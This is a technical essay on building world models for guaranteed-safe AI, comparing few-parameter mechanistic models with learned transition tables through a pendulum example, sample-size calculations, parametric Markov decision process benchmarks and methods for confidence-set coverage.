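# Mechanistic models with few parameters versus generic learned dynamics as a basis for safety guarantees

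## What does a safety guarantee need from a model of the world?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical statement, backed by a proof or a calculated bound, that the system will stay within limits people have set. Control engineers already produce such guarantees for drones and robots, and a group of AI researchers argues that far more capable systems should have them too. Any guarantee about effects in the world requires a model of the world, which can be built in two broad ways. A mechanistic model describes the processes that its builders believe produce the behaviour, usually with equations from physics, and leaves only a few constants unknown. With generic learned dynamics, the modeller assumes little about the mechanism and uses data to fit a flexible model, such as a table of transition probabilities, a neural network or a Gaussian process (a statistical method that interpolates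 between observations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction). The choice affects how much data a guarantee needs and how it can fail.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its environment. The safety specification defines, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The certificate can be a yes-or-no proof or a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. A weaker option is an estimate of that bound that converges on the right value as computation grows, though the paper counts this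 as a strong guarantee only when someone can tell how far off a finite run still is. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err towards allowing too many possible outcomes.

An appendix defines such a certificate formally. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no harm occurs. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. Because ψ(π, m) depends only on the policy and the model, a proof about it can be valid even if m is wrong about the actual world.

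Without the world model m, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what happens in the world as a result. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that someone has tampered with) as a property that can be defined this way and physical safety as one that cannot. Testing an autonomous car on the road also relies on a model, though an unwritten one, of how other drivers behave. If the car drives a million miles without a human stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions on the roads stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and then the figure may no longer hold.

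### A pendulum and a table of 50,000 rows

A small example makes the choice of model concrete. A rod of length l hangs from a motorised pivot with a mass M at its end. Many times a second a controller reads the angle, measured from straight down, and the speed of rotation, and then picks a torque for the motor. Newtonian mechanics gives the motion:

angular acceleration = −(g/l) sin(angle) − (c/Ml²) speed + (1/Ml²) torque + noise

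The first term is gravity pulling the mass back towards the bottom, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The second is friction at the pivot, which this equation takes to be proportional to speed, with coefficient c. The third is the motor's push, and Ml² is the pendulum's resistance to being turned. Noise stands for disturbances such as draughts and motor jitter. The length, the mass and the friction coefficient are unknown.

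The safety property is that a swing never passes a given angle, say 60 degrees. If the noise can occasionally be large, the property has to be weakened to an upper bound on the probability that a swing passes that angle during a run of fixed length. The verifier must prove the property for a particular controller.

The generic model contains no mechanics. The modeller divides the range of angles into 100 intervals and the range of speeds into another 100, which gives 10,000 cells, and allows the motor 5 torque settings. The model is a table with 50,000 rows, one for each combination of cell and torque. Each row holds its own probability distribution over the cell the pendulum will be in a moment later. In principle a row needs 9,999 numbers, because its 10,000 probabilities must add up to one, but most of them are zero because the pendulum can reach only a few neighbouring cells in one short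 step.

Each row of the table has to be filled separately, so a thousand gentle swings near the bottom leave the rows for 59 degrees empty. Filling them requires swinging the pendulum to 59 degrees, which is risky when it must not pass 60. The equation uses the same three constants at every angle, so gentle swings also provide information about steep ones, provided the equation still holds at those angles.

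### Sets of models, and models that are wrong

The pendulum's angle and speed make up its *state*, the quantities that describe it at one moment. Its length, mass and friction coefficient are *parameters*, unknown constants in the equations. The pendulum can pass through any number of states with the same three parameters.

Measurements never fix the parameters exactly. From a record of swings, an engineer can compute a *confidence set*, a region of possible values for (l, M, c), by a method that captures the true values with a stated probability such as 95 per cent. The verifier must then verify the controller for every triple in the region. Suppose the region misses the true values with probability 0.05, and the chance of passing 60 degrees is 0.001 for the worst triple inside it. If the noise in the new run is independent of the old data, the overall chance of failure is at most the sum,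 0.051. Nearly all of that bound comes from the chance that the region misses the true values rather than from the draughts, so a tighter proof about the controller would barely lower it without a more reliable confidence set.

A *credal set* is more general. It is a set of probability models, none preferred over the others, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, use convex sets, in which any mixture of two members is also a member, because the data a system meets in use often follow a different distribution from the data it learned from. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI allows credal sets by letting the world model return a set of distributions at each state and action. The pendulum's confidence set is easy to convert into this form, since each triple gives one distribution over the next moment. However,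 a separate set at every step lets the verifier's worst case use a different triple each time, as though the rod could change length in mid-swing. The resulting bound is still sound but more pessimistic than necessary.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) takes a Bayesian approach to the same goal. It starts from probabilities over rival hypotheses about the world and searches for one that is both plausible and cautious, to bound the chance of a violation under the true but unknown hypothesis.

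All of this presumes that the truth is somewhere in the set. *Structural misspecification* is the case in which no choice of parameters makes the equations correct. The pivot might stick at low speed, or the rod might bend. More data would then shrink the confidence set around a triple that describes no real pendulum, and the 95 per cent would lose its meaning. (The table has a milder version of the trouble. A cell covers many slightly different angles and speeds, and a single distribution cannot be exactly right for all of them. Finer cells reduce the error, at the price of more rows.)

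Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much a faulty model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts 100 times a second for ten seconds takes 1,000 steps. Over that run, the guaranteed probability is about 90 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The formula suits errors that occur at random. A model that leaves out a sticking pivot is wrong every time the pendulum slows down, so no small ε describes the error and the formula can't give a useful guarantee.

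Proponents of the approach would remedy this by widening the model until it contains the truth. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post by one of the co-authors, concedes that the guarantees concern a model and never the world itself, but answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without specifying the temperature. For the pendulum, one might add a disturbance that can take any value up to a limit large enough to cover the sticking and the bending. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie's explanation of an earlier proposal by Dalrymple, states the requirement as a hypothesis: the set of world models must be large enough that reality is not too far from it. Knowing whether the set is large enough is much harder than stating the condition.

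### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The pendulum examples below do not come from their paper.

| Level | World model | On the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | A controller that learned by trial and error |
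| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next angle and speed |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to known human-made ones | A program that proposes equations of motion with probabilities attached, and ranks the textbook equation high |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The textbook equation with ranges for l, M and c, after engineers have gone through it |
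| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law | The same equation plus a disturbance term, with a proof that together they cover whatever physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Only claims such as a cap on the torque the controller requests |

Level 4 depends on the term "sound abstraction". An abstraction is sound if, whenever the real dynamics take one state to another in a single step, the abstract dynamics, started from the abstract description of the first state, allow every abstract state that describes the second. Tegmark (2023) described this ambition in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

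Dalrymple and colleagues put world models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous. By their own description, Level 5 has no world model, and a textbook mechanics equation comes with no proof that it accounts for what it leaves out. Level 3 suits most mechanistic models better, with Level 4 as a goal to work towards. The reply to critics describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation its engineers had fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, but adding three springs to the simulation made it good enough for the robot to beat most humans. The springs are a simple and useful mechanistic model, but they do not reach Level 4 because, as the reply grants, this abstraction has no certified bound on its error. The reply suggests adding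 a monitor that would switch to a backup controller when real data drift away from the model.

Generic learned dynamics are mostly at Level 1. In practice, the table of 50,000 rows belongs with the black boxes too. Anyone can read any row, but an expert who reads that a certain row gives a 0.31 chance of moving to the next cell can check that number only against more data. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, where a guarantee is most needed. They rate some learned models higher. A Bayesian learner that infers explicit theories is at Level 2, or at 4 if its product passes further checks, and a language model that writes world models as readable programs is at 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how closely people audit the result. A single system can also combine levels, using strict models for its sensors and looser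 ones for the people around it.

### The strategy, and who argues for it

An engineer can write down equations for the mechanism, leaving unknown only the constants that nobody can look up, and use data to compute a confidence set for those constants. The verifier must then approve the controller for every value in the set. Because the data have to determine three numbers rather than 50,000 distributions, the amount of data needed should depend on the number of constants, not the number of states.

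Dalrymple and colleagues do not make the argument in the last sentence. They favour hand-built models because people best understand the assumptions in them and can see where those assumptions stop applying. Their scale does not account for how much data a model needs. They do compare complexity when defending the use of a separate world model, arguing that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a readable model may be easier to obtain than a readable policy. Dalrymple's programme thesis notes in a footnote that free parameters can hide bias.

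Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes a more closely related argument about testing devices. Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answer in a vast unstructured list of multiplication facts. Passing 120 tests gives no evidence that the program will multiply an untested pair correctly, because the only available theory of the program is the list itself, and any untested entry could be wrong. If the program instead follows a rule that covers all pairs, every test is evidence about that rule. Worden concludes that, in general, a more complex theory needs more testing before anyone should trust it. Applying this to models of an environment is a further step, though a short one. Each row of the pendulum's table needs its own evidence, whereas a few good measurements may be enough to set the three unknown parameters in its equation, if the equation has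 the right form.

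## How much data does a model with few unknown parameters save?

We can work out the saving for the pendulum by comparing how many samples the table and the equation each need to reach the same accuracy with the same confidence.

### Filling the table

The table is a *Markov decision process*, a model with finitely many states (the cells) and actions (the torque settings) in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. When these probabilities must be estimated from data, a guarantee usually relies on an *interval Markov decision process*, which gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. The verifier then computes the guarantee using the worst values the ranges allow.

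Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard way to compute the ranges. Suppose a row of the table has N samples and each interval may miss the true probability with chance γ. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability, gives an interval that extends this far on either side of the observed frequency:

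√( ln(2/γ) / 2N )

The guarantee requires every interval in the table to be right at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of each interval's chance of being wrong, so the modeller divides the total allowed probability of error among all the transitions.

Suppose each cell of the pendulum's table can lead to ten others, so that the 50,000 rows contain 500,000 transitions. For an overall confidence of 99.9 per cent, the confidence interval for each transition probability may fail with probability 0.001/500,000, or two in a billion. Estimating each probability to within 0.01 then requires N = ln(10⁹)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 104,000 samples for every combination of cell and torque, and about 5.2 billion in total. At 100 samples a second, collecting them would take 600 days, even if the pendulum visited all the rows equally often.

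The number of samples is large mainly because the sampling is repeated for 50,000 rows. A single interval at 99.9 per cent confidence would need 38,000 samples. Dividing the allowed error among half a million intervals raises the number per row by a factor of only 2.7, because it depends on the logarithm of γ.

Tighter confidence intervals help a little. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs about a third as many samples as Hoeffding's when the true probability is near 0.1. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, but that its worst-case width shrinks at the same rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Tighter bounds also can't remove the need for more samples as a table gains rows. *Mathematical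 methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) collects lower bounds showing that the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy in a general table grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. Roughly, this is because any state could have a slightly better action that only data from that state would reveal.

Those lower bounds apply to finding a good policy. Verifying one fixed controller takes fewer samples, because the controller picks one torque in each cell and the verifier can ignore the other four rows. Verification for the pendulum would still take close to a billion samples, minus any that could be skipped for cells the controller never reaches.

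### Fitting three coefficients

In the equation of motion, the three unknown constants appear as three coefficients. Over a time step of 0.01 seconds,

change in speed = 0.01 × (−a sin(angle) − b speed + d torque) + noise

where a = g/l, b = c/Ml² and d = 1/Ml². The angle's own change follows from the speed and involves no unknown constant. Estimating a, b and d is ordinary linear regression, and the length, mass and friction follow from them.

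We assume the noise in each step is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per second. Dividing this by the time step gives a typical error of 1 radian per second squared in each sample's measurement of angular acceleration. Each measurement is imprecise, but every sample helps estimate the same three parameters.

To compare the equation with the table, we need to express the equation's error in transition probabilities. The equation predicts a bell curve for the next speed, and errors in the coefficients shift the curve's centre. A shift of m changes the probability of landing in any cell, or any group of cells, by at most about 0.4 × m/0.01. To keep this change within 0.01, m can be at most 0.00025 radians per second, so the predicted acceleration must be right to within 0.025 radians per second squared.

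How many samples that takes depends on how widely the pendulum moves while the engineer collects them. Take a rod 1 metre long and motor settings from −2 to 2 newton metres, and suppose the test swings reach 60 degrees. The root-mean-square sizes of the three features in the data are then roughly 0.61 for the sine of the angle, 2.2 radians per second for the speed and 1.4 newton metres for the torque. The largest values the model must handle are 0.87, 3.1 and 2, each about 1.4 times the typical size. If the features are uncorrelated, standard regression theory bounds the error in the predicted acceleration, at all states at once and with 99.9 per cent confidence, by

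√( 16.3 × (r₁² + r₂² + r₃²) / N )

where each r is a feature's largest value divided by its typical size in the data. The number 16.3 is the level that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds once in a thousand times. The squared ratios add up to 6, so N is about 156,000, or 26 minutes of swinging. That is the cost of one and a half rows of the table, and about 33,000 times less than the whole of it.

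An engineer who considers it too risky to swing the pendulum to 60 degrees can still use the equation with data from smaller swings, but needs more data. With swings a tenth as large, the first two ratios are ten times greater and the sum rises from 6 to 402. Reaching the same accuracy at 60 degrees then takes about 10 million samples, or 29 hours, and the saving falls to a factor of 500.

These figures favour the equation in several ways. Most importantly, they assume that it has the right form. They also assume normal noise of known size, and the regression formula treats the features as fixed in advance, although in a real run earlier noise affects later angles and speeds.

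The gap widens as the model grows. With a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 intervals and still ten successors per cell, the table needs more than 600 billion samples, or two centuries of swinging, while the regression needs the same number as before. A second joint in the rod would double the number of state variables, which would increase the original grid from 10,000 cells to 100 million but add only a few constants.

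Learning theory has a general form of this result. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studies linear mixture models, in which the true transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known models and only the weights are unknown. A queue is approximately a linear mixture model over short time steps, with the arrival and service rates as the weights. For these models, *Horizon-Free and Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) calculates the covering number, which is how many models it takes to approximate every member of the family to accuracy ε. The data needed to distinguish between the possible models grow with the logarithm of the covering number. This logarithm is proportional to d ln(B/ε), where B limits the size of the weights, and does not depend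 on the number of states.

### A theorem with two unknown constants

Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, prove a bound that does allow for earlier noise affecting later features. Their theorem covers systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Θ φ(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

where x is the state, u the input, w the noise, φ a list of known functions of state and input (the features) and Θ a matrix of unknown coefficients. The pendulum fits this form, and so does a drone. Least squares chooses the Θ that minimises the squared prediction errors along a single trajectory of T steps. Once T is large enough, the error in Θ is, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no more than

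(90κ / ps) × √( [n + ln(1/δ) + k ln(10F² / ps²)] / T )

Here n is the number of state variables, k the number of features, κ a measure of the noise and F the greatest length of the feature vector. The error shrinks with the square root of T, so halving it takes four times the data. The error depends explicitly on the size of the system only through the square root of n + k.

The constants s and p measure excitation, which is how strongly the noise and random inputs vary the system's behavior. For any weighted combination of the features, with weights scaled to unit length, the next value must have a magnitude of at least s with probability at least p, whatever has happened so far. If some combination almost always stays near zero, s or p is tiny, and both are in the denominator. Musavi and colleagues prove that positive values of s and p exist and do not depend on T. Their proof relies on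 the fact that a continuous, positive function on a closed and bounded set has a positive minimum, but it does not show how small that minimum is. Both constants may therefore shrink as the system grows. Earlier work ruled this out for bilinear systems, whose equations multiply states by inputs, but the general question is open. The theorem confirms the square-root rate, but it does not show that the amount of data needed depends only on the number of coefficients.

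The theorem also has a list of conditions:

- The engineer knows all the features and measures the full state.
- The features are real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify; functions with a kink or a perfectly flat stretch do not.
- The noise and the random part of the input are independent from step to step, average zero, stay within fixed limits and are not confined to a set of zero volume, such as a few isolated values.
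- The system is stable enough for bounded disturbances to keep it in a bounded region, either by itself or under a known stabilising controller.

Failing a condition does not always matter. A motor with only five torque settings fails the third condition, but this does no harm because torque enters the pendulum's equation in direct proportion, so its coefficient can be estimated from data at any non-zero setting. If the equation instead contained the sine of the torque, and the only settings were π and −π, the sine would always be zero and no amount of data would determine the coefficient.

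A model with only two unknown coefficients can still be impossible to learn from data. In one example, a coefficient multiplies a function that is zero until the state passes 4, but the noise and inputs can never push the state past 3, so even a very long run gives no information about that coefficient. In a version with many state variables and unbounded noise, the state does sometimes reach the region where the function is nonzero, but the probability falls exponentially as the number of variables grows. Learning two coefficients can therefore require an amount of data that is exponential in the number of variables. Requiring the features to be real-analytic rules out functions that are flat over a whole region, but not ones that are nearly flat. For example, a drag term that rises with the ninth power of speed would be almost undetectable in data from slow motion.

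In simulation, the theorem's rate holds up well. Musavi and colleagues tested a pendulum with two unknown coefficients and a drone with 13 state variables, four inputs and seven unknown physical quantities, such as the inverse of its mass. Averaged over 20 trials, the errors fell with the square root of T in both. The theoretical bound was much looser than the actual errors, which makes it a better guide to scaling than a source of certificates. To bring the relative error below one in ten thousand and keep it there, least squares on the pendulum needed about 160,000 samples, or 27 minutes of simulated time. Choosing inputs for their information value cut this to about 41,000. (A method that keeps every parameter value consistent with a known limit on the noise needed only 3,500, by a slightly different stopping rule, but took 16 times as long to compute.)

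The features in the theorem need not come from physics. One of the paper's examples is a neural network with smooth activations in which only the last layer's weights are unknown. Such a network may have thousands of features, compared with three for the pendulum, and k grows accordingly. A table can be written the same way, with one feature per row that equals 1 in that row and 0 elsewhere, but the theorem doesn't cover these features because they are discontinuous. Physics provides a short list of features that is good enough to describe the motion everywhere.

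### From intervals to a region of parameters

Verification software often needs a finite model even when the system's equations are continuous. A *parametric Markov decision process* keeps the states of a table but replaces each transition probability with a formula in a few shared parameters. For the pendulum, all 500,000 entries would become formulas in a, b and d.

The simplest way to use shared parameters is *parameter tying*. If two transitions have exactly the same formula, their counts are repeated trials of one experiment, so the modeller can pool them. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) shows that the resulting set of possible models is contained in the set obtained without tying. The intervals narrow because each is estimated from more data and because fewer intervals share the allowed error. Tying achieves little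 on the pendulum. A swing to the left is the mirror image of a swing to the right, so tying pairs the rows and only halves the data needed. It would be a mistake to pool the counts for cells at 20 and 21 degrees, because they depend on the same three constants through different formulas.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, go further. One of their examples is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, the chance of getting a message through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the v's are known and depend on the position and the θ's are the unknown reliabilities of the channels. The method has four steps:

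1. Count the transitions in the data, pooling those with identical formulas.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the value of each distinct formula, dividing the allowed error among the formulas.
3. Turn each interval into a constraint on the parameters. If the data put the chance of success at one position between 0.5 and 0.6, then v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, which confines (θ₁, θ₂) to a strip of the plane.
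4. Intersect all the strips. If every interval is right, the true parameters lie in every strip, so the region left over contains them with at least the stated confidence.

The region then gives new bounds on every formula, including formulas for transitions that never occurred in the data. Suppose one transition has probability θ and another, elsewhere in the model, has probability 1 − θ, and the data give the interval from 0.4 to 0.7 for each. The second interval implies that θ is between 0.3 and 0.6, so θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and so must 1 − θ. With separate intervals, the verifier could set both probabilities to 0.7, which is impossible because they must sum to 1.

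### Why the exact problem needs relaxing

Ideally, a verifier would find the policy that does best against the worst single point in the region, but this is hard because the same parameters appear throughout the model. The usual algorithm, robust value iteration, works through the states one at a time, finds the worst probabilities the model allows for each action, and picks the action that does best under them. This is valid only if the worst case at one state does not restrict the worst case at another. Suppose the data show that the reliabilities of the rover's two channels add up to 1. The channels cannot both be poor, but the algorithm would assume a poor first channel where the rover uses the first and a poor second channel where it uses the second. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) gives the example of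 a drone between obstacles, where wind may push it into the left one or the right one but is unlikely to do both.

Respecting such links makes the problem NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* that a related task, calculating exactly how the best achievable result varies with the parameters, also takes too much computation to be practical for many models, because different policies are best in different parts of the parameter space.

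Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of models until the state-by-state algorithm applies. The enlarged set still contains the truth whenever the original does, so the guarantee remains valid and only becomes more cautious. They compare three ways of doing it. The tightest keeps the region as it is but allows a different point of it for each state and action, like the rod that changes length in mid-swing. It requires a small optimisation (a linear program) for every state and action in every round. The second method finds the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region and hands these to an ordinary interval model, at a cost of two linear programs per formula, once. The third finds the range of each parameter separately, which encloses the region in a box, and calculates the formulas' ranges from the box. (Where formulas multiply parameters together, all three first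 replace each product with straight-line bounds, which enlarges the region a little more.)

### Results on six benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories with random actions for each simulated system and built all the models from the same data at 99.9 per cent confidence. They calculated lower and upper bounds on the performance of the policy that is best in the true system. The baseline was an interval model that already used parameter tying. Computations stopped after two hours. The table gives the bounds for one version of each benchmark.

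| Benchmark and quantity | States | Tied intervals | Box around parameters | Formula by formula | Tightest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, chance of success | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.044 to 0.922 | 0.599 to 0.635 | Timed out |
| Aircraft, chance of avoiding a collision | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.92 | 0.55 to 0.928 | 0.754 to 0.85 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Betting game, expected final money | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
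| Two betting games, expected final money | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | 25.4 to 31.7 | Timed out | Timed out |
| Underwater glider, expected travel time | 4,757 | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.1 | 75.6 to 76 | Timed out |
| Customer engagement, expected cost | 1,994 | 38.4 to 49.3 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 39.8 to 45 | 39.8 to 45 |

The effect on guarantees is clearest for the rover, whose model has 9.6 million transitions but only six parameters and 1,543 distinct formulas. From the same 100,000 trajectories, the formula-by-formula method certifies a probability of success of at least 0.599, while the interval model gives a lower bound of zero, which guarantees nothing. The formula-by-formula method takes only slightly longer, at 2,306 seconds against 2,169. It fails only on the pair of betting games, which has 185,209 distinct formulas and so needs twice that many linear programs.

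Replacing the parameter region with the smallest box around it can give looser bounds than ignoring the links between formulas altogether. On the engagement benchmark, a model of how customers respond to marketing, plain intervals put the expected cost between 38.4 and 49.3, while the box puts it between 16.6 and 5,422. The loss is smaller on the aircraft benchmark. An example in the paper's appendix shows the cause. Suppose the data fix the average of θ₁ and θ₂ at exactly one half but do not constrain either parameter separately. The region is then the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, with each parameter between 0 and 1. The smallest box around that line is the whole unit square, where the average can also be anything from 0 to 1, so the constraint on the average is lost. The engagement model is vulnerable to this because its five parameters are the shares of five types of customer and must add up to one.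 An engineer who gives a verifier only a separate error bar for each physical constant makes the same mistake. Intersecting the box's intervals with the original ones reduces the loss, but the bounds are still looser than those from the region itself.

In a second experiment on smaller models, the software gathered data in stages and used what it had learned so far to choose where to explore. The tightest method then reached a given guarantee with up to ten times fewer trajectories than tied intervals did. This saving is much smaller than the pendulum's factor of 33,000, probably mainly because the baseline was stronger. The smaller models had at most 30,746 transitions each, which tying had already reduced to at most 1,283 distinct formulas, whereas the pendulum's table started with 500,000 transitions and no shared structure. The simulated systems also obeyed their formulas exactly. If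 the formulas are wrong, the strips may have no point in common, which is evidence against the formulas.

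## When can a confidence set for the parameters be trusted?

A verifier that approves a controller for every parameter value in a confidence set depends on the set's *coverage*, the actual probability that it contains the true values. If the stated coverage is 95 per cent and the actual coverage is 82, the set misses the truth more than three times as often as the certificate assumes, and nothing in the verifier's calculation would reveal it. Coverage depends on how the engineer computes the set and on what the noise is like. (It also presumes that the equations have the right form.)

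### Large-sample regions

The usual methods start from the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data under given parameter values θ. Its logarithm, ℓ(θ), has its peak at the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. If the peak is sharp, nearby values of θ explain the data much less well. The *Fisher information matrix* F measures this sharpness in every direction:

Fᵢⱼ = −E[ ∂²ℓ / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ ]

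where E is the average over repetitions of the experiment. If the noise is normal with known standard deviation σ, then F = (1/σ²) Σ gₜgₜᵀ, where gₜ lists the derivatives of the t-th predicted measurement with respect to the parameters. In the pendulum's regression these are, apart from signs, the sine of the angle, the speed and the torque. The large-sample confidence set is the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ F (θ − θ̂) ≤ μ

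with μ taken from the chi-squared distribution. For three parameters μ is 7.8 at 95 per cent confidence and 16.3 at 99.9 per cent, the figure behind the earlier estimate of 26 minutes of swinging. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the data barely distinguish one value from another.

The *likelihood-ratio region* uses the same threshold but follows the likelihood itself. It keeps every θ for which

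2[ ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ) ] ≤ μ

In linear regression with normal noise of known size and features fixed in advance, ℓ is exactly quadratic. The two regions are then identical, and their coverage is exact for any number of samples. In most other cases, only limit theorems justify the threshold, and these apply as the number of samples goes to infinity.

With a worse sensor, the pendulum is no longer an easy case. Suppose the sensor reads only the angle, twice a second. The engineer must then solve the equation of motion between readings, and the predicted angles depend nonlinearly on the parameters. The ellipsoid is based on the curvature of ℓ at the estimate, but the likelihood may fall steeply on one side and gently on the other. The ellipsoid also depends on whether the engineer estimates the length l or the ratio g/l, and it can include impossible values such as negative friction. The likelihood-ratio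 region doesn't depend on that choice, but its threshold still comes from large-sample theory. *Nonlinear Regression Analysis* (2024) points out that the true coverage of such regions is generally unknown, so the term "exact", which statisticians often use for them, is misleading.

*State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (2026) measures the shortfall by simulation. The process drifts back towards its average at an unknown rate while noise pushes it away, and the measurements have errors of their own. The table shows how often intervals for the logarithm of that rate contained the true value, which should be about 95 per cent of the time. A *profile likelihood* interval is the likelihood-ratio method for a single parameter, with all the others refitted at each value. (It can also show whether the data determine the parameter at all.)

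| Measurements per data set | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample interval | 97% | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| Profile likelihood interval | 93% | 96.5% | 95% | 94% |

Each figure comes from 200 simulated data sets, so chance could move it by about three percentage points, but not by thirteen. Coverage was better with 100 measurements than with 500, probably because the intervals from 100 were very wide, with the upper end typically 30 times the lower. At 500 measurements, the profile intervals had a smaller median width than these intervals but contained the truth more often, so narrowness alone does not explain the lower coverage.

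Other simulations also favour the profile method. *Revisiting inference for ARMA models* compares the two methods on 36,000 simulated time-series models and finds that profile intervals cover at least as well as Fisher-based ones for every model size and series length. *Nonlinear Regression Modelling* reaches a similar conclusion from earlier simulation studies. These results are good evidence for choosing the profile method over the ellipsoid, but they apply only to the systems simulated, so a certificate still needs a theorem.

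### Flipping the signs of the residuals

Csáji, Campi and Weyer (2015), in *Sign-Perturbed Sums*, prove exact coverage for linear regression at any sample size, without knowing the distribution of the noise. Their method tests one candidate θ at a time. For the pendulum with full measurements, it works as follows:

1. For each sample, calculate the residual, the measured acceleration minus the acceleration that θ predicts. Multiply each residual by its list of features and add up the results to get the sum H₀. (The least-squares estimate is the θ that makes H₀ zero.)
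2. Toss a fair coin for each residual, reverse its sign if the coin lands tails, and calculate the sum again. Do this m − 1 times with fresh coins to get H₁, H₂ and so on.
3. Rescale the sums to allow for how strongly the data excite each feature, then rank all m of them by length, breaking ties at random.
4. Reject θ if H₀ is among the q longest. Otherwise keep it.

The confidence set contains every θ that the test does not reject, with the same coin tosses used for all candidates. Its coverage is exactly 1 − q/m, so m = 100 and q = 5 give 95 per cent.

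In the proof, the candidate is the true θ, so the residuals are the noise itself. If the noise is symmetric about zero, a disturbance of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3, so once the sizes of the disturbances are fixed, their signs are fair coin tosses. Using more fair coin tosses to decide which signs to flip gives new signs that are equally random and independent of the originals. H₀ and the m − 1 flipped sums are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and H₀ is equally likely to land at any of the m ranks. The method rejects the true θ only when H₀ is among the q longest, which happens with probability q/m.

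For a false θ, each residual also contains a systematic error. These errors add up in H₀ but mostly cancel in the flipped sums. For example, with one parameter, a feature that always equals 1 and 400 samples, an error of Δ in θ adds 400Δ to H₀ but typically only about 20Δ to a flipped sum. If θ is far from the true value, H₀ is therefore longer than nearly all the flipped sums, and the method rejects θ.

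The noise must be independent from step to step and symmetric about zero, but its distribution may change at every step and need not have a finite variance. A draught that always blows from the left would break the symmetry. *Perturbed Datasets Methods for Hypothesis Testing and Structure of Corresponding Confidence Sets* (Kolumbán, Vajk and Schoukens, 2014) replaces the sign flips with random reorderings of the residuals. This works for asymmetric noise, provided that every ordering of the disturbances is equally likely. However, reordering has no effect on a feature that never changes, so the resulting confidence set doesn't bound the coefficient of a constant term.

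Confidence regions can contain the true parameters less often than stated when the noise is not independent. Csáji and colleagues simulated noise with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring steps and computed 95 per cent regions from 200 samples. Coverage fell to 88.8 per cent for sign-perturbed sums and 88.3 per cent for the large-sample ellipsoid. Keeping each random sign for ten steps in a row raised the coverage of sign-perturbed sums to 94.4 per cent, but this variant is an approximation without a proof.

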